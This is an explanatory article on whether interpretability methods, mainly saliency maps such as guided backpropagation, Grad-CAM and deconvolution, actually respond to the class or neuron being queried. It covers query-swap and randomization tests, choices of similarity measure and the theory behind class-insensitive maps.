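# Interpretability outputs that stay the same whatever question they are asked

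## What does it mean for an explanation to ignore the question?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained machine-learning model gets from an input to an output. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside the model, sometimes billions of them, so researchers build separate tools to inspect it. Many of these tools need the user to choose a query, which is the thing to be explained, such as why the model labeled a photograph "cat" or what makes one unit deep inside the model respond. Some tools return almost the same output whichever query the user picks, and an output that would have been the same for any query can't be evidence about the one the user chose.

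In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave a photograph of a cat and a dog to an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. They drew heat maps of the pixels that counted towards the label "tiger cat", then did the same for "boxer", the breed of dog. One method they used, guided backpropagation, traces a label's score backwards through the model to the pixels. Its two maps were sharp and detailed, but nearly identical. Grad-CAM, the method the paper proposed, gave a coarse patch over the cat for "tiger cat" and over the dog for "boxer". Anyone who saw only the guided backpropagation map for "tiger cat" would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because it shows only when the two maps are compared.

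### Model, input and query

We can write an explanation as E(f, x, q), the output of a method E for a model f, an input x and a query q. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) uses nearly the same notation for saliency maps, which are heat maps over the pixels of an image. The paper writes g(x, M, y) for an input x, a model M and an output class y, and notes that y doesn't have to be the correct class or the model's top guess.

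Some papers don't list the query q as a separate input. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, also treats an explanation as a function, but one that takes "what is to be explained" as a single input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) writes E(x), leaving the model and the class implicit. The shorthand does no harm there because the paper is mostly about the model's weights, but it makes it easy to forget that somebody chose q and could have chosen differently.

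The meaning of q depends on the kind of method. An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a chosen output. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), the query is a target neuron, usually the output for the correct class. Selvaraju and colleagues also allow the query to be a word in a generated caption or the answer to a question about the picture. For a language model, the query is typically a token (a word or piece of a word) that the model might produce next.

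A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property q, such as the tense of a sentence, from the model's internal state. Other methods take a piece of the model as the query. A neuron description is a short text about what makes a given neuron respond, and feature visualization synthesises an image that strongly activates a given neuron. Researchers can also apply either method to a direction, a vector that mixes many neurons and that they often take to represent a concept. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such images for whole classes by searching for the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the score of the chosen class and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. Feature visualization outputs an image and takes no input x, so it reduces to E(f, q).

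### From pixels to probabilities and back

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Dive into Deep Learning, an online textbook, points out that without a function of this kind, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

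The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. With two classes, logits a and b, and an added constant c, the probability of the first class is

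exp(a + c) / [exp(a + c) + exp(b + c)]

= exp(c)·exp(a) / (exp(c)·[exp(a) + exp(b)]) = exp(a) / [exp(a) + exp(b)],

and the same cancellation works for any number of classes. Only the gaps between logits matter to the probabilities. Attribution methods, however, usually explain one logit at a time. Anything in the picture that raises all the logits equally will therefore turn up in the attribution for every class, though it did nothing to decide between them. Explaining the probability instead has its own cost. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score for their synthetic images because a search can also raise a class's probability by pushing the other classes down, and they wanted an image about the one class.

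Most methods in this area use gradients to get from a logit back to the pixels. The gradient of a logit is a list of slopes, one per pixel, each giving how fast the logit would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. Backpropagation computes all of them in one sweep from the logit down to the image, multiplying by the local slope at each step. A ReLU has slope 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so the sweep passes through active neurons and stops at the rest. Simonyan and colleagues made the original gradient saliency map by drawing the size of each pixel's slope as a heat map.

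The query enters this computation only at the start of the sweep, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe as setting the chosen class to 1 and every other class to 0. Below the last layer, the weights and activations are the same for "tiger cat" as for "boxer". Any difference between the two maps must therefore pass from that starting point down through every layer, and a rule that damps it on the way will make the maps more alike. Guided backpropagation differs from the true gradient only in how it treats the ReLU. Yet Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that the plain gradient map changed greatly from class to class while the guided map barely changed.

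### Query sensitivity

Query sensitivity is how much an explanation E(f, x, q) changes when the question q changes but the model f and the input x stay fixed. An output that barely changes is query-invariant. The amount of change depends on how we measure similarity between outputs. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls this property target sensitivity and found that researchers had evaluated it only for heat maps.

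Dependence on the question is easy to confuse with dependence on the input or on the weights. An explanation should normally change with the input, and it should change with the weights because they hold what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested dependence on the weights with the model-randomization test, which replaces a trained model's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not.

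An explanation can have almost any combination of these properties. An edge detector traces outlines in a picture, so its output changes with every new picture, but it has no access to weights or classes. Adebayo and colleagues showed that this output can look strikingly like a saliency map. The gradient of a linear model equals the model's weights, so it changes with the weights and the class but is the same for every input. A program that receives the label "cat" and outlines the cat using separate cat-finding software would follow the query and the picture faithfully but reveal nothing about the model under study.

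Grad-CAM is a less artificial case. It passed the randomization test, but Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the top 5 per cent of pixels in its maps for a model's two most probable classes on the same image. They could not reject the hypothesis that the typical overlap was half or more for two common image models, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but could reject it for a third, DenseNet-201. Some of that overlap may be correct, because a classifier's top two classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, tried seven methods on one image with several target classes and identified Grad-CAM as the exception that responded to the class. One image is weak evidence, but the two results need not conflict, since whether Grad-CAM's maps respond to the class can depend on the model and on which classes are compared.

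### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Suppose a linear classifier scores photographs as cat or dog from three measurements: how much fur is visible, how clearly whiskers show, and whether there is a tree branch. It is given a photograph of a cat on a branch. Branches mostly appear in pictures of birds, so a branch counts slightly against "cat" and heavily against "dog".

| | Fur | Whiskers | Branch | Logit |
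|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weights for cat | 2 | 2 | −1 | |
| Weights for dog | 1 | 1 | −4 | |
| Weight × input, cat | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Weight × input, dog | 2 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Cat, negatives dropped and rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Dog, negatives dropped and rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |

Weight times input splits each logit into one contribution per feature, with nothing left over. It is hard to dispute as an attribution here, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that on a linear model any method meeting three standard axioms, including that the contributions add up properly, must give exactly this answer.

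The contributions for cat and dog are different. The logits are 5 and −1, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 99.8 per cent. Dropping the negative terms leaves 4, 2, 0 for cat and 2, 1, 0 for dog. If we then divide each row by its largest entry, so that both maps fill the same colour scale, both rows become 1, 0.5, 0, and the two pictures are identical even though the method was sensitive to the query.

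Subtracting the original dog row from the cat row splits the six-point gap between the logits by feature. Fur accounts for two points, whiskers for one and the branch for three. The branch is therefore half the reason this model ranks cat above dog, but it is the only feature that is blank in both pictures.

Real methods take both of these steps. Grad-CAM ends by setting negative values to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step the maps sometimes spread beyond the chosen class and located objects less well. Gu and Tresp observe that published saliency maps are each rescaled separately to fill the colour range, which hides any difference in magnitude between them. They tested guided backpropagation on photographs with several correct labels, making a map for each label. The maps for different labels had almost exactly the same zero pixels, but their average values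 differed, in some pairs by as much as 80 per cent of the larger average. The maps therefore did depend on the class, but rescaling them for display removed this difference. Still, a difference in overall brightness explains little, and Gu and Tresp had to rescale and subtract the maps to find class-specific pixels.

Taking absolute values, as the original gradient saliency map does, can also hide a difference. By the shift rule, subtracting the average of the two logits from each turns 5 and −1 into 3 and −3 without changing the probabilities. Doing the same to the contributions, feature by feature, gives 1, 0.5 and 1.5 for cat and −1, −0.5 and −1.5 for dog. With absolute values the two maps are identical, even though every feature that favours cat counts equally against dog. Dropping the negative values instead leaves the dog map empty. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out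 of their comparison because such maps cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

The same arithmetic shows that "why cat?" is ambiguous. Fur contributed most to the original cat logit of 5, but the branch contributed most to putting cat above dog. An explanation of why the model gave cat rather than dog is called contrastive, and dog, the named alternative, is its foil. Gu and Tresp argue that an attribution for a single logit explains that score, while a prediction depends on the difference between scores.

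### Why sameness is only a warning sign

Identical outputs for two queries are a reason to investigate, but they don't by themselves prove that the method is at fault. In the toy example, the attribution was correct and the later processing hid the answer. Matching outputs can also reflect the model accurately. If the dog weights had been exactly half the cat weights, the rescaled maps would have matched because the model used the three features in the same proportions for both classes. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the model from a source other than the suspect method.

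Such evidence exists for the cat and the dog. It comes from occlusion, which *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes as the simplest technique of this kind. Occlusion slides a small grey square across the picture and records how far the chosen class's score falls at each position. It is slow, and the size and colour of the square are arbitrary, but it measures how the model responds when part of the picture is hidden. Selvaraju and colleagues ran it on their photograph, and the result for "tiger cat" closely matched the Grad-CAM map, which covered the cat and left out the dog. So the classifier's cat score did depend mainly on the cat, and the near-identical guided backpropagation maps missed a real difference.

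## How can one test whether an explanation depends on the question?

The comparison of two maps of the cat and dog photograph was a test on a single picture. A query-swap test makes the same comparison with numbers and over many inputs. It has five steps:

1. Keep the model f and the input x fixed, along with every setting of the explanation method.
2. Choose two queries, q₁ and q₂.
3. Compute both outputs, E(f, x, q₁) and E(f, x, q₂).
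4. Measure how similar the two outputs are.
5. Repeat over many inputs and compare the average similarity with a reference level.

The last step is easy to leave out, but the average means little without it. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so saliency maps of unrelated pictures may look somewhat alike. Suppose a method's maps for two labels on the same picture correlate at 0.6 on average. If its maps for different pictures correlate at 0.55, changing the label alters the map almost as much as changing the whole picture, and the method is quite sensitive to the question. If its maps for different pictures correlate at only 0.05, the output depends much more on the picture than on the question.

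Some methods also need a baseline for how much the map changes when the query stays the same. RISE, for example, hides random parts of a picture many times, records the class's score each time, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. Two runs with the same query will differ a little, so a new query has to change the map by more than a repeat run does.

The procedure also works for other kinds of query. For a language model, q₁ and q₂ can be two candidate next tokens after the same prompt, and the outputs are two lists of scores for the words of the prompt. For a neuron, the second query can be another neuron in the same layer, and for a direction it can be a random vector of the same length. A probe takes more work, because testing another property requires training a second one. If the outputs are texts or synthesised images, step 4 needs a different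 measure, such as how often a judge can match each output to its neuron.

### Choosing the second query

When two queries are very different, matching outputs are stronger evidence of a problem, but differing outputs are weaker evidence that the method works. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) compared the maps for the classes with the highest and lowest scores. This needs no human labelling, and the maps for two such classes should rarely match. For one picture, the top class was "cat" and the lowest was "bed", and guided backpropagation produced almost identical maps for the two. They regard the test as necessary but not sufficient, since a bad method can also produce dissimilar maps.

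A random class is usually almost as distant, because most of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of these experiments, are absent from any one picture. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) picked two classes at random and compared their maps on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used the same pair for every picture, so the result may not hold for other pairs. Comparison with a random class, which some researchers call the random-logit test, shows whether the label affects the output, but not whether the effect is correct, because nobody knows what the map for an absent class should look like.

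Users often want to know why the model preferred its answer to the next most likely one, so the runner-up class is often the most relevant comparison. But matching maps are also hardest to interpret in that comparison, as with the top-5-per-cent overlap that Williamson and colleagues measured.

A picture with two objects gives a clearer expectation, because the maps for the two objects should mostly cover different places. Deng and colleagues tried this with a picture of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat. Guided backpropagation and two other methods produced very similar maps for both animals. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the picture did better, but its map for the cat also covered the dog. The expectation is still a human guess, since a model may use one object as evidence about the other. Only a test in which the experimenter controls what the model relies on, and so knows the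 right answer, removes that doubt.

### Similar by which measure?

Researchers have used at least six measures for step 4. Pearson correlation compares the pixel values in two maps after subtracting each map's average. Spearman correlation does the same with the pixels' ranks. Cosine similarity treats each map as a vector and measures the angle between the two vectors, and L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that the maps have in common. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches.

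The choice of similarity measure can decide whether a paper reports two maps as nearly identical or as not overlapping at all. For example, two four-pixel maps with values (4, 3, 1, 0) and (3, 4, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12 + 0 + 0) / 26, or 0.92. Every pixel moves by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 4, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6·4 / (4·15) = 0.6. The highest pixel differs, so top-1 overlap is zero, but the top two pixels are the same pair, so top-2 overlap is 100 per cent.

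| Pair of maps | Spearman | Pearson | Cosine | SSIM | L2 distance | Top-1 | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1, 0) and (3, 4, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0% | 100% |
| The same pair, with 10 added to every pixel | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0% | 100% |
| (4, 3, 1, 0) and (8, 6, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 5.1 | 100% | 100% |
| (4, 3, 1, 0) and (−4, −3, −1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 10.2 | 0% | 0% |

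The SSIM column treats the four pixels as one patch and leaves out two small constants in the formula.

Adding 10 to every pixel in two maps doesn't change which pixels stand out, but it raises the maps' cosine similarity almost to 1. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor choice for maps with a high background level. It is more useful for signed vectors, and researchers also use it inside the network to check whether signals from different classes converge as they travel back toward the input.

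L2 distance has the opposite weakness. In the third row, the second map is only a brighter copy of the first, but the distance is more than twice that of the first pair. Deng and colleagues saw this problem with deep Taylor decomposition, which divides a class's score among the neurons of each lower layer in turn. Its average distance between classes was larger than that of guided backpropagation, which looked like sensitivity to the class. But the large distances came from pictures in which one of the two maps was completely blank, because the method gave no relevance to a class with a negative logit. In the other pictures, the two maps were almost identical.

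The last row compares a map with its exact negative. The correlations are −1, as they should be, but taking absolute values would make them +1. SSIM is +1 even when the signs are kept, because it multiplies a −1 from the means by a −1 from the covariance.

Normalising each map by its largest value removes the brightness problem from L2 distance and SSIM and doesn't change the correlations. Setting negative values to zero can raise the correlations, because large areas of shared zeros count as agreement. The two correlations can also differ on real maps. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which compares an image model's maps before and after randomising its weights, the maps had a higher Pearson correlation than rank correlation.

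Spearman correlation on signed maps is a reasonable default for most query-swap tests, and top-k overlap is worth adding if users will look only at the brightest spots. Both measures are unreliable for maps with very fine detail. Shifting a speckled map by one pixel can sharply lower its correlation with the original, even though the two look the same to a viewer, so it helps to repeat the comparison on blurred maps.

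### The highest class against the lowest

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, ran the query-swap test on the image classifier VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class. For each picture, they made one map for the class with the highest score and one for the class with the lowest. For one picture labelled "fence", the highest class was "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and the lowest was "black widow spider". They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two maps. They reasoned that the lowest class isn't in the picture, so its map should be uninformative and the correlation close to zero.

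Guided backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer tested, and so did excitation backpropagation, which passes credit down from a class through positive weights only. Contrastive excitation backpropagation scored closest to zero. It makes a second map for an artificial "not this class" output, whose weights are those of the class with the signs reversed, and subtracts this map from the first. The subtraction cancels whatever the two maps have in common.

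A third group of methods, including Grad-CAM, had negative correlations. These methods add up the contributions of a layer's feature detectors at each position in the picture, so evidence for the class and evidence against it offset each other. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the network, which has learned to treat evidence for the highest-scoring class as evidence against the lowest-scoring one.

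Li and colleagues ran the same kind of swap with Pearson correlation, and averaged the results over two collections of photographs and two classifiers.

| Method | Average correlation, highest against lowest class |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 |
| Gradient | 0.46 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 |
| Occlusion | −0.10 |
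| RISE | −0.24 |

Integrated gradients, the second method in the table, averages the gradient along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two pictures. The scores at the top and bottom of the table are easy to interpret, but the gradient's score of 0.46 could mean high or low sensitivity, depending on how similar its maps are for unrelated pictures.

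The two papers disagree about negative scores. Rebuffi and colleagues treat zero as the ideal, whereas Li and colleagues count anything near or below zero as a good result. The second reading seems better to me.

A correlation of zero means that the ranking of pixels in one map does not predict their ranking in the other. A strongly negative correlation means that the second map roughly reverses the ranking in the first, which can be the correct answer. If the corgi's face pushes "black widow spider" to the bottom of the list, a map that marks the face as strong evidence against the spider explains the low score, while an uninformative map would not.

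A negative score doesn't guarantee that a method follows the question closely. A method that draws one map for each picture and flips its sign for unlikely classes would score −1. Comparing the maps for two unlikely classes would expose this, because they would be identical.

Rebuffi and colleagues also proposed meta-saliency, an extra step that makes a method respond more to the class. They first train the network for a single step on the picture, with the chosen class as its label and a learning rate of 0.001, and then compute the map for that class from the slightly altered weights. This requires one more forward and backward pass through the network. They expected that a step towards "black widow spider" on a picture without a spider would destroy the structure in the map for that class. The correlations between the maps for the highest and lowest class weakened for nearly all methods.

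Meta-saliency's training step depends on the query, so the two maps come from slightly different models, neither exactly the one under study. Some of the added sensitivity may therefore come from the training step. Meta-saliency also weakens negative correlations, including any that were correct.

### Changing the model instead of the question

The model-randomization test changes the model f while keeping the input and the query fixed. Adebayo and colleagues ran a cascading version, in which they replaced the weights with random ones block by block, starting from the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. They also ran an independent version, in which they randomised one layer at a time and kept the original weights in the others. They tested Inception v3 (a large ImageNet classifier) and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

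The first stage of the cascade, which randomises only the last layer, is close to a query swap. It replaces the weights behind a class's logit with a random vector, so the new map is computed for a random direction instead of the class. Later stages also change how the network processes the picture, which a query swap never does.

Neither test can replace the other. A map of the last layer's activity at each position changes with the weights but is the same for every class, so it passes the randomization test and fails the query swap. A program that outlines whatever object the label names passes the query swap, but it fails the randomization test because it doesn't use the model's weights.

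The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the signs of the values were kept. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, a bird was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation between absolute values also showed a resemblance to the original maps. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. They explained the resemblance by noting that the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the bird's shape shows through whatever the gradient is.

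Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test's outcome depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. Similar maps would then not be evidence about the method. To separate the effect of the task from that of the method, they joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the picture from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one. On tasks like this, guided backpropagation passed the test it had failed before, and the plain gradient also passed. They concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods.

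This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, but not that it depends on the query, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than different classes within one network. A method can reflect what a network has learned to ignore and still return the same map for every class, so their result is compatible with the correlation near 1 that Rebuffi and colleagues found.

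In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights, but reject the randomization test as a way to rank methods. Their starting point was that guided backpropagation does badly on this test, yet clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients when they blurred patches of the picture and checked whether the maps had predicted the effect on the model's output.

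They gave two reasons for the conflict. The first is that noisy maps do better on the test. They proved that, under certain conditions, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when two maps have no covariance, as is the case for maps of random noise. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, and a faithful map should change little if the model changes little. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't either, so a correct map must leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a classifier and randomised the rest, a lake surface and an area of grass stayed irrelevant in the maps. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, randomising a single layer left the 1,000 logits clearly correlated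 with their old values.

Both points also apply to query swaps. A method that returned fresh noise for each query would have a similarity score close to zero, which Rebuffi and colleagues consider ideal, and only a repeat run with the same query would reveal the noise. Since all classes share the layers below the last, correct maps for two classes will have some blank areas in common, which is another reason to expect a similarity above zero.

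The blurring result supports guided backpropagation less than it may seem to. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so a map that outlines this object for every class can predict quite well how blurring will change the correct class's score. A stricter test would check whether the map for a second class predicts how blurring changes that class's score.

The randomization test is still used regularly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to models that locate objects as well as naming them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes low similarity after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because random noise would also have given low similarity. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the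 test necessary but not sufficient. They list guided backpropagation as failing and integrated gradients as passing, a simpler verdict than the mixed one Adebayo and colleagues reached.

Other recent evaluations use neither test. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compared attribution methods by how well they predict the effect of removing pixels, how well they locate the object, and how stable they are under small changes to the picture. For each method, they chose whether to take absolute values based on which setting scored better on a small validation set. With VGG16, guided backpropagation placed its highest-scoring pixel on the object 89 per cent of the time, the best result among the established methods. All these measures use only one class per picture, so a method can do well without responding to the class.

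## Why do guided backpropagation and deconvolution draw the same picture for every class and neuron?

Rebuffi et al. and Li et al. both found that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for an image's highest-scoring class and its lowest-scoring class. Deconvolution, an older method, has the same weakness. Both methods follow the gradient's route from the output back to the pixels, but differ from the ordinary gradient mainly in how they handle each ReLU. This change makes the maps much sharper but removes most of their dependence on the class.

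### Three ways back through a ReLU

The image models here are convolutional networks. Each filter, a small block of weights, moves across the picture and responds to one patch at a time. Many of these networks also have max-pooling layers, which shrink the filters' output by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used deconvolution to find the pattern in a photograph that had activated a particular neuron. They set all other activations in that neuron's layer to zero and ran the network in reverse, down to the pixels. Max-pooling has no exact inverse, so they recorded the position of each maximum, which they called a switch, and sent the signal back to that position. At each ReLU they set negative values to zero, because the activations they wanted to reconstruct are never negative.

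Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution matches the gradient computation everywhere except at the ReLU. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling. Deconvolution had no switches to use in this network, and it failed to give recognisable pictures for the higher layers. They combined deconvolution's ReLU rule with the gradient's and called the result guided backpropagation.

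Let y be a ReLU's input on the forward pass, R the signal it receives from the layer above on the backward pass, and T the signal it passes to the layer below. A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

- Plain gradient: T = R · [y > 0]
- Deconvolution: T = R · [R > 0]
- Guided backpropagation: T = R · [y > 0] · [R > 0]

| y | R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
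|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The condition y > 0 is the forward mask, a record of which neurons were active. The condition R > 0 is the backward ReLU. A negative R means that the neuron lowers the score under study, and Springenberg and colleagues dropped these signals because they wanted to see what raised the score. They noted that the result is no longer a true gradient. Dropping these signals is like dropping the negative terms in the cat and dog example, except that it happens at every ReLU instead of once at the end.

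### A different neuron, the same photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, pointed out that the output of such a method depends on both the neuron the user selects and the ReLU masks and pooling switches recorded during the forward pass. They called the masks and switches the bottleneck information.

Researchers using deconvolution ordinarily change the neuron and the photograph together. For each feature detector, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations in a large set of photographs and projected each one back to the pixels. The pictures for a dog-face detector therefore started from photographs of dogs, and those for a keyboard detector from photographs of keyboards. These pictures would have differed even if the reverse pass had ignored the choice of neuron. Zeiler and Fergus had also observed that switches are specific to one photograph,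 so the reconstruction resembles a small piece of that photograph.

To separate the two influences, Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and kept the masks and switches fixed. They then ran the reverse pass from three starting points:

- the most active neuron;
- a random neuron, provided that its picture wasn't blank;
- a random mixture of all the neurons, with no negative weights.

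Deconvolution, the plain gradient, and a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation each produced nearly the same picture for the most active neuron as for the mixture of neurons. The pictures were especially similar in the layer that holds the class logits, where the most active neuron corresponds to the network's predicted class and the mixture corresponds to no particular class.

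Their explanation is that the saved information largely determines the picture. To see how much it contains, they trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the first network's output, with or without the masks and switches. The error with switches alone was 64% of the error with masks alone, and with both it was 54%. They compared this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Phase fixes where each wave's crests fall, and the picture's edges survive if one keeps the phase but randomises the strength of every wave. Masks and switches likewise record where neurons responded but not how strongly.

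The saved information isn't enough to produce a sharp picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight versions of the reverse pass, and only those with the backward ReLU recovered the edges. One of these did so without switches, by sending each signal to the centre of its pooling window.

They judged the neuron swap by eye, and the main text shows it for only one photograph, so it doesn't establish how small the differences are on average. A segmentation test helps explain why the pictures look convincing. They used the maps to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs, then measured how much of the combined area of these outlines and hand-drawn ones overlapped. With AlexNet, the plain gradient scored 57 per cent and the hybrid 56, against 48 for deconvolution and 46 for a fixed blob. More than half of the object categories weren't among the classes the network had learned. This suggests that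 the gradient and the hybrid tend to pick out whatever object is in the foreground, so a user who asks about that object will see a map that looks right.

### How the backward ReLU brings back the picture

The swap showed that the choice of neuron hardly matters, but not how the backward rule produces this effect. A network with a two-pixel picture is enough to show how. Suppose both pixels have the value 1, and one hidden layer of five neurons feeds two classes, A and B.

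| Neuron | Weights on the pixels | Input to its ReLU | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | 2 |

Neuron 5 is off, so the logits are −3 for A and 3 for B. The reverse pass multiplies each neuron's pixel weights by its weight for the chosen class and adds up the results. The plain gradient uses neurons 1 to 4 and gives

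A: 3(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) − 2(2, 1) − (1, 2) = (−2, −1)

B: −(1, 0) − 2(0, 1) + (2, 1) + (1, 2) = (2, 1).

The two maps are exact opposites, which is correct, because brightening either pixel raises B's score and lowers A's. Guided backpropagation keeps only active neurons with a positive weight for the class. These are neurons 1 and 2 for A and neurons 3 and 4 for B, and each pair adds up to (3, 3). The maps are identical even though they share no neurons, and both are the original picture with its values tripled. Deconvolution also includes neuron 5, which gives (2, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B.

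The pictures match exactly only because of the numbers in the table, but they tend to be similar in general. Ignoring any bias, a neuron is active when its weights have a positive dot product with the input image. If we add up the weights of active neurons using only positive multipliers, the sum also has a positive dot product with the image, whichever neurons we include. The gradient can use negative multipliers too, so its dot product with the image need not be positive.

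Nie and colleagues turned this tendency into a theorem about a network with random weights. Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the logits. For class k, the logit is

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ · max(wᵢ · yⱼ, 0),

where yⱼ is the j-th patch of the picture x, wᵢ is the i-th filter, and Vᵢⱼₖ is the weight that class k gives to that filter at that position. Every weight is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

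At patch j, guided backpropagation adds up max(Vᵢⱼₖ, 0) · wᵢ over the filters that are active there. With many filters, the average term approaches its expected value. The class weights and the filters are independent, so this expected value splits into two factors:

E[max(V, 0)] · E[w · [w · y > 0]] = (c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖.

The first factor is the average class weight, with negative weights set to zero. It is the same positive number for every class, so the class k no longer appears in the formula. The second factor is the average filter, with inactive filters counted as zero. The parts of the active filters perpendicular to the patch can point in any direction, so they cancel in the average and leave only the direction of the patch. Putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the original picture.

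For the other two methods, one of these factors is zero. Under the plain gradient, the first factor becomes E[V], which is zero because positive and negative class weights cancel. Under deconvolution, the second becomes E[w], which is zero because inactive filters cancel active ones. Nie and colleagues proved that both maps approach random noise in this network.

The last step of the proof treats all patches as vectors of equal length. In a real photograph, dividing each patch by its own length would even out bright and dark areas, so we should expect a copy with flattened contrast. The weights don't have to follow independent bell curves, though. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, obtained a similar result assuming only that the weights have no preferred direction.

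### Small filters, pooling and depth

The number of filters needed for a good copy is roughly proportional to the number of weights in each filter. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour picture has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand such filters would bring the error in the average filter below 0.1. A fully connected layer needs far more neurons because each one receives the whole picture. When Nie and colleagues shrank a photograph of a tabby cat to 64 × 64 pixels, each neuron still received 12,288 values. Guided backpropagation gave a worse picture with 70,000 of these neurons than with 64 filters in a convolutional network. The sharpness of these maps is therefore partly a result of small filters, regardless of what the network has learned.

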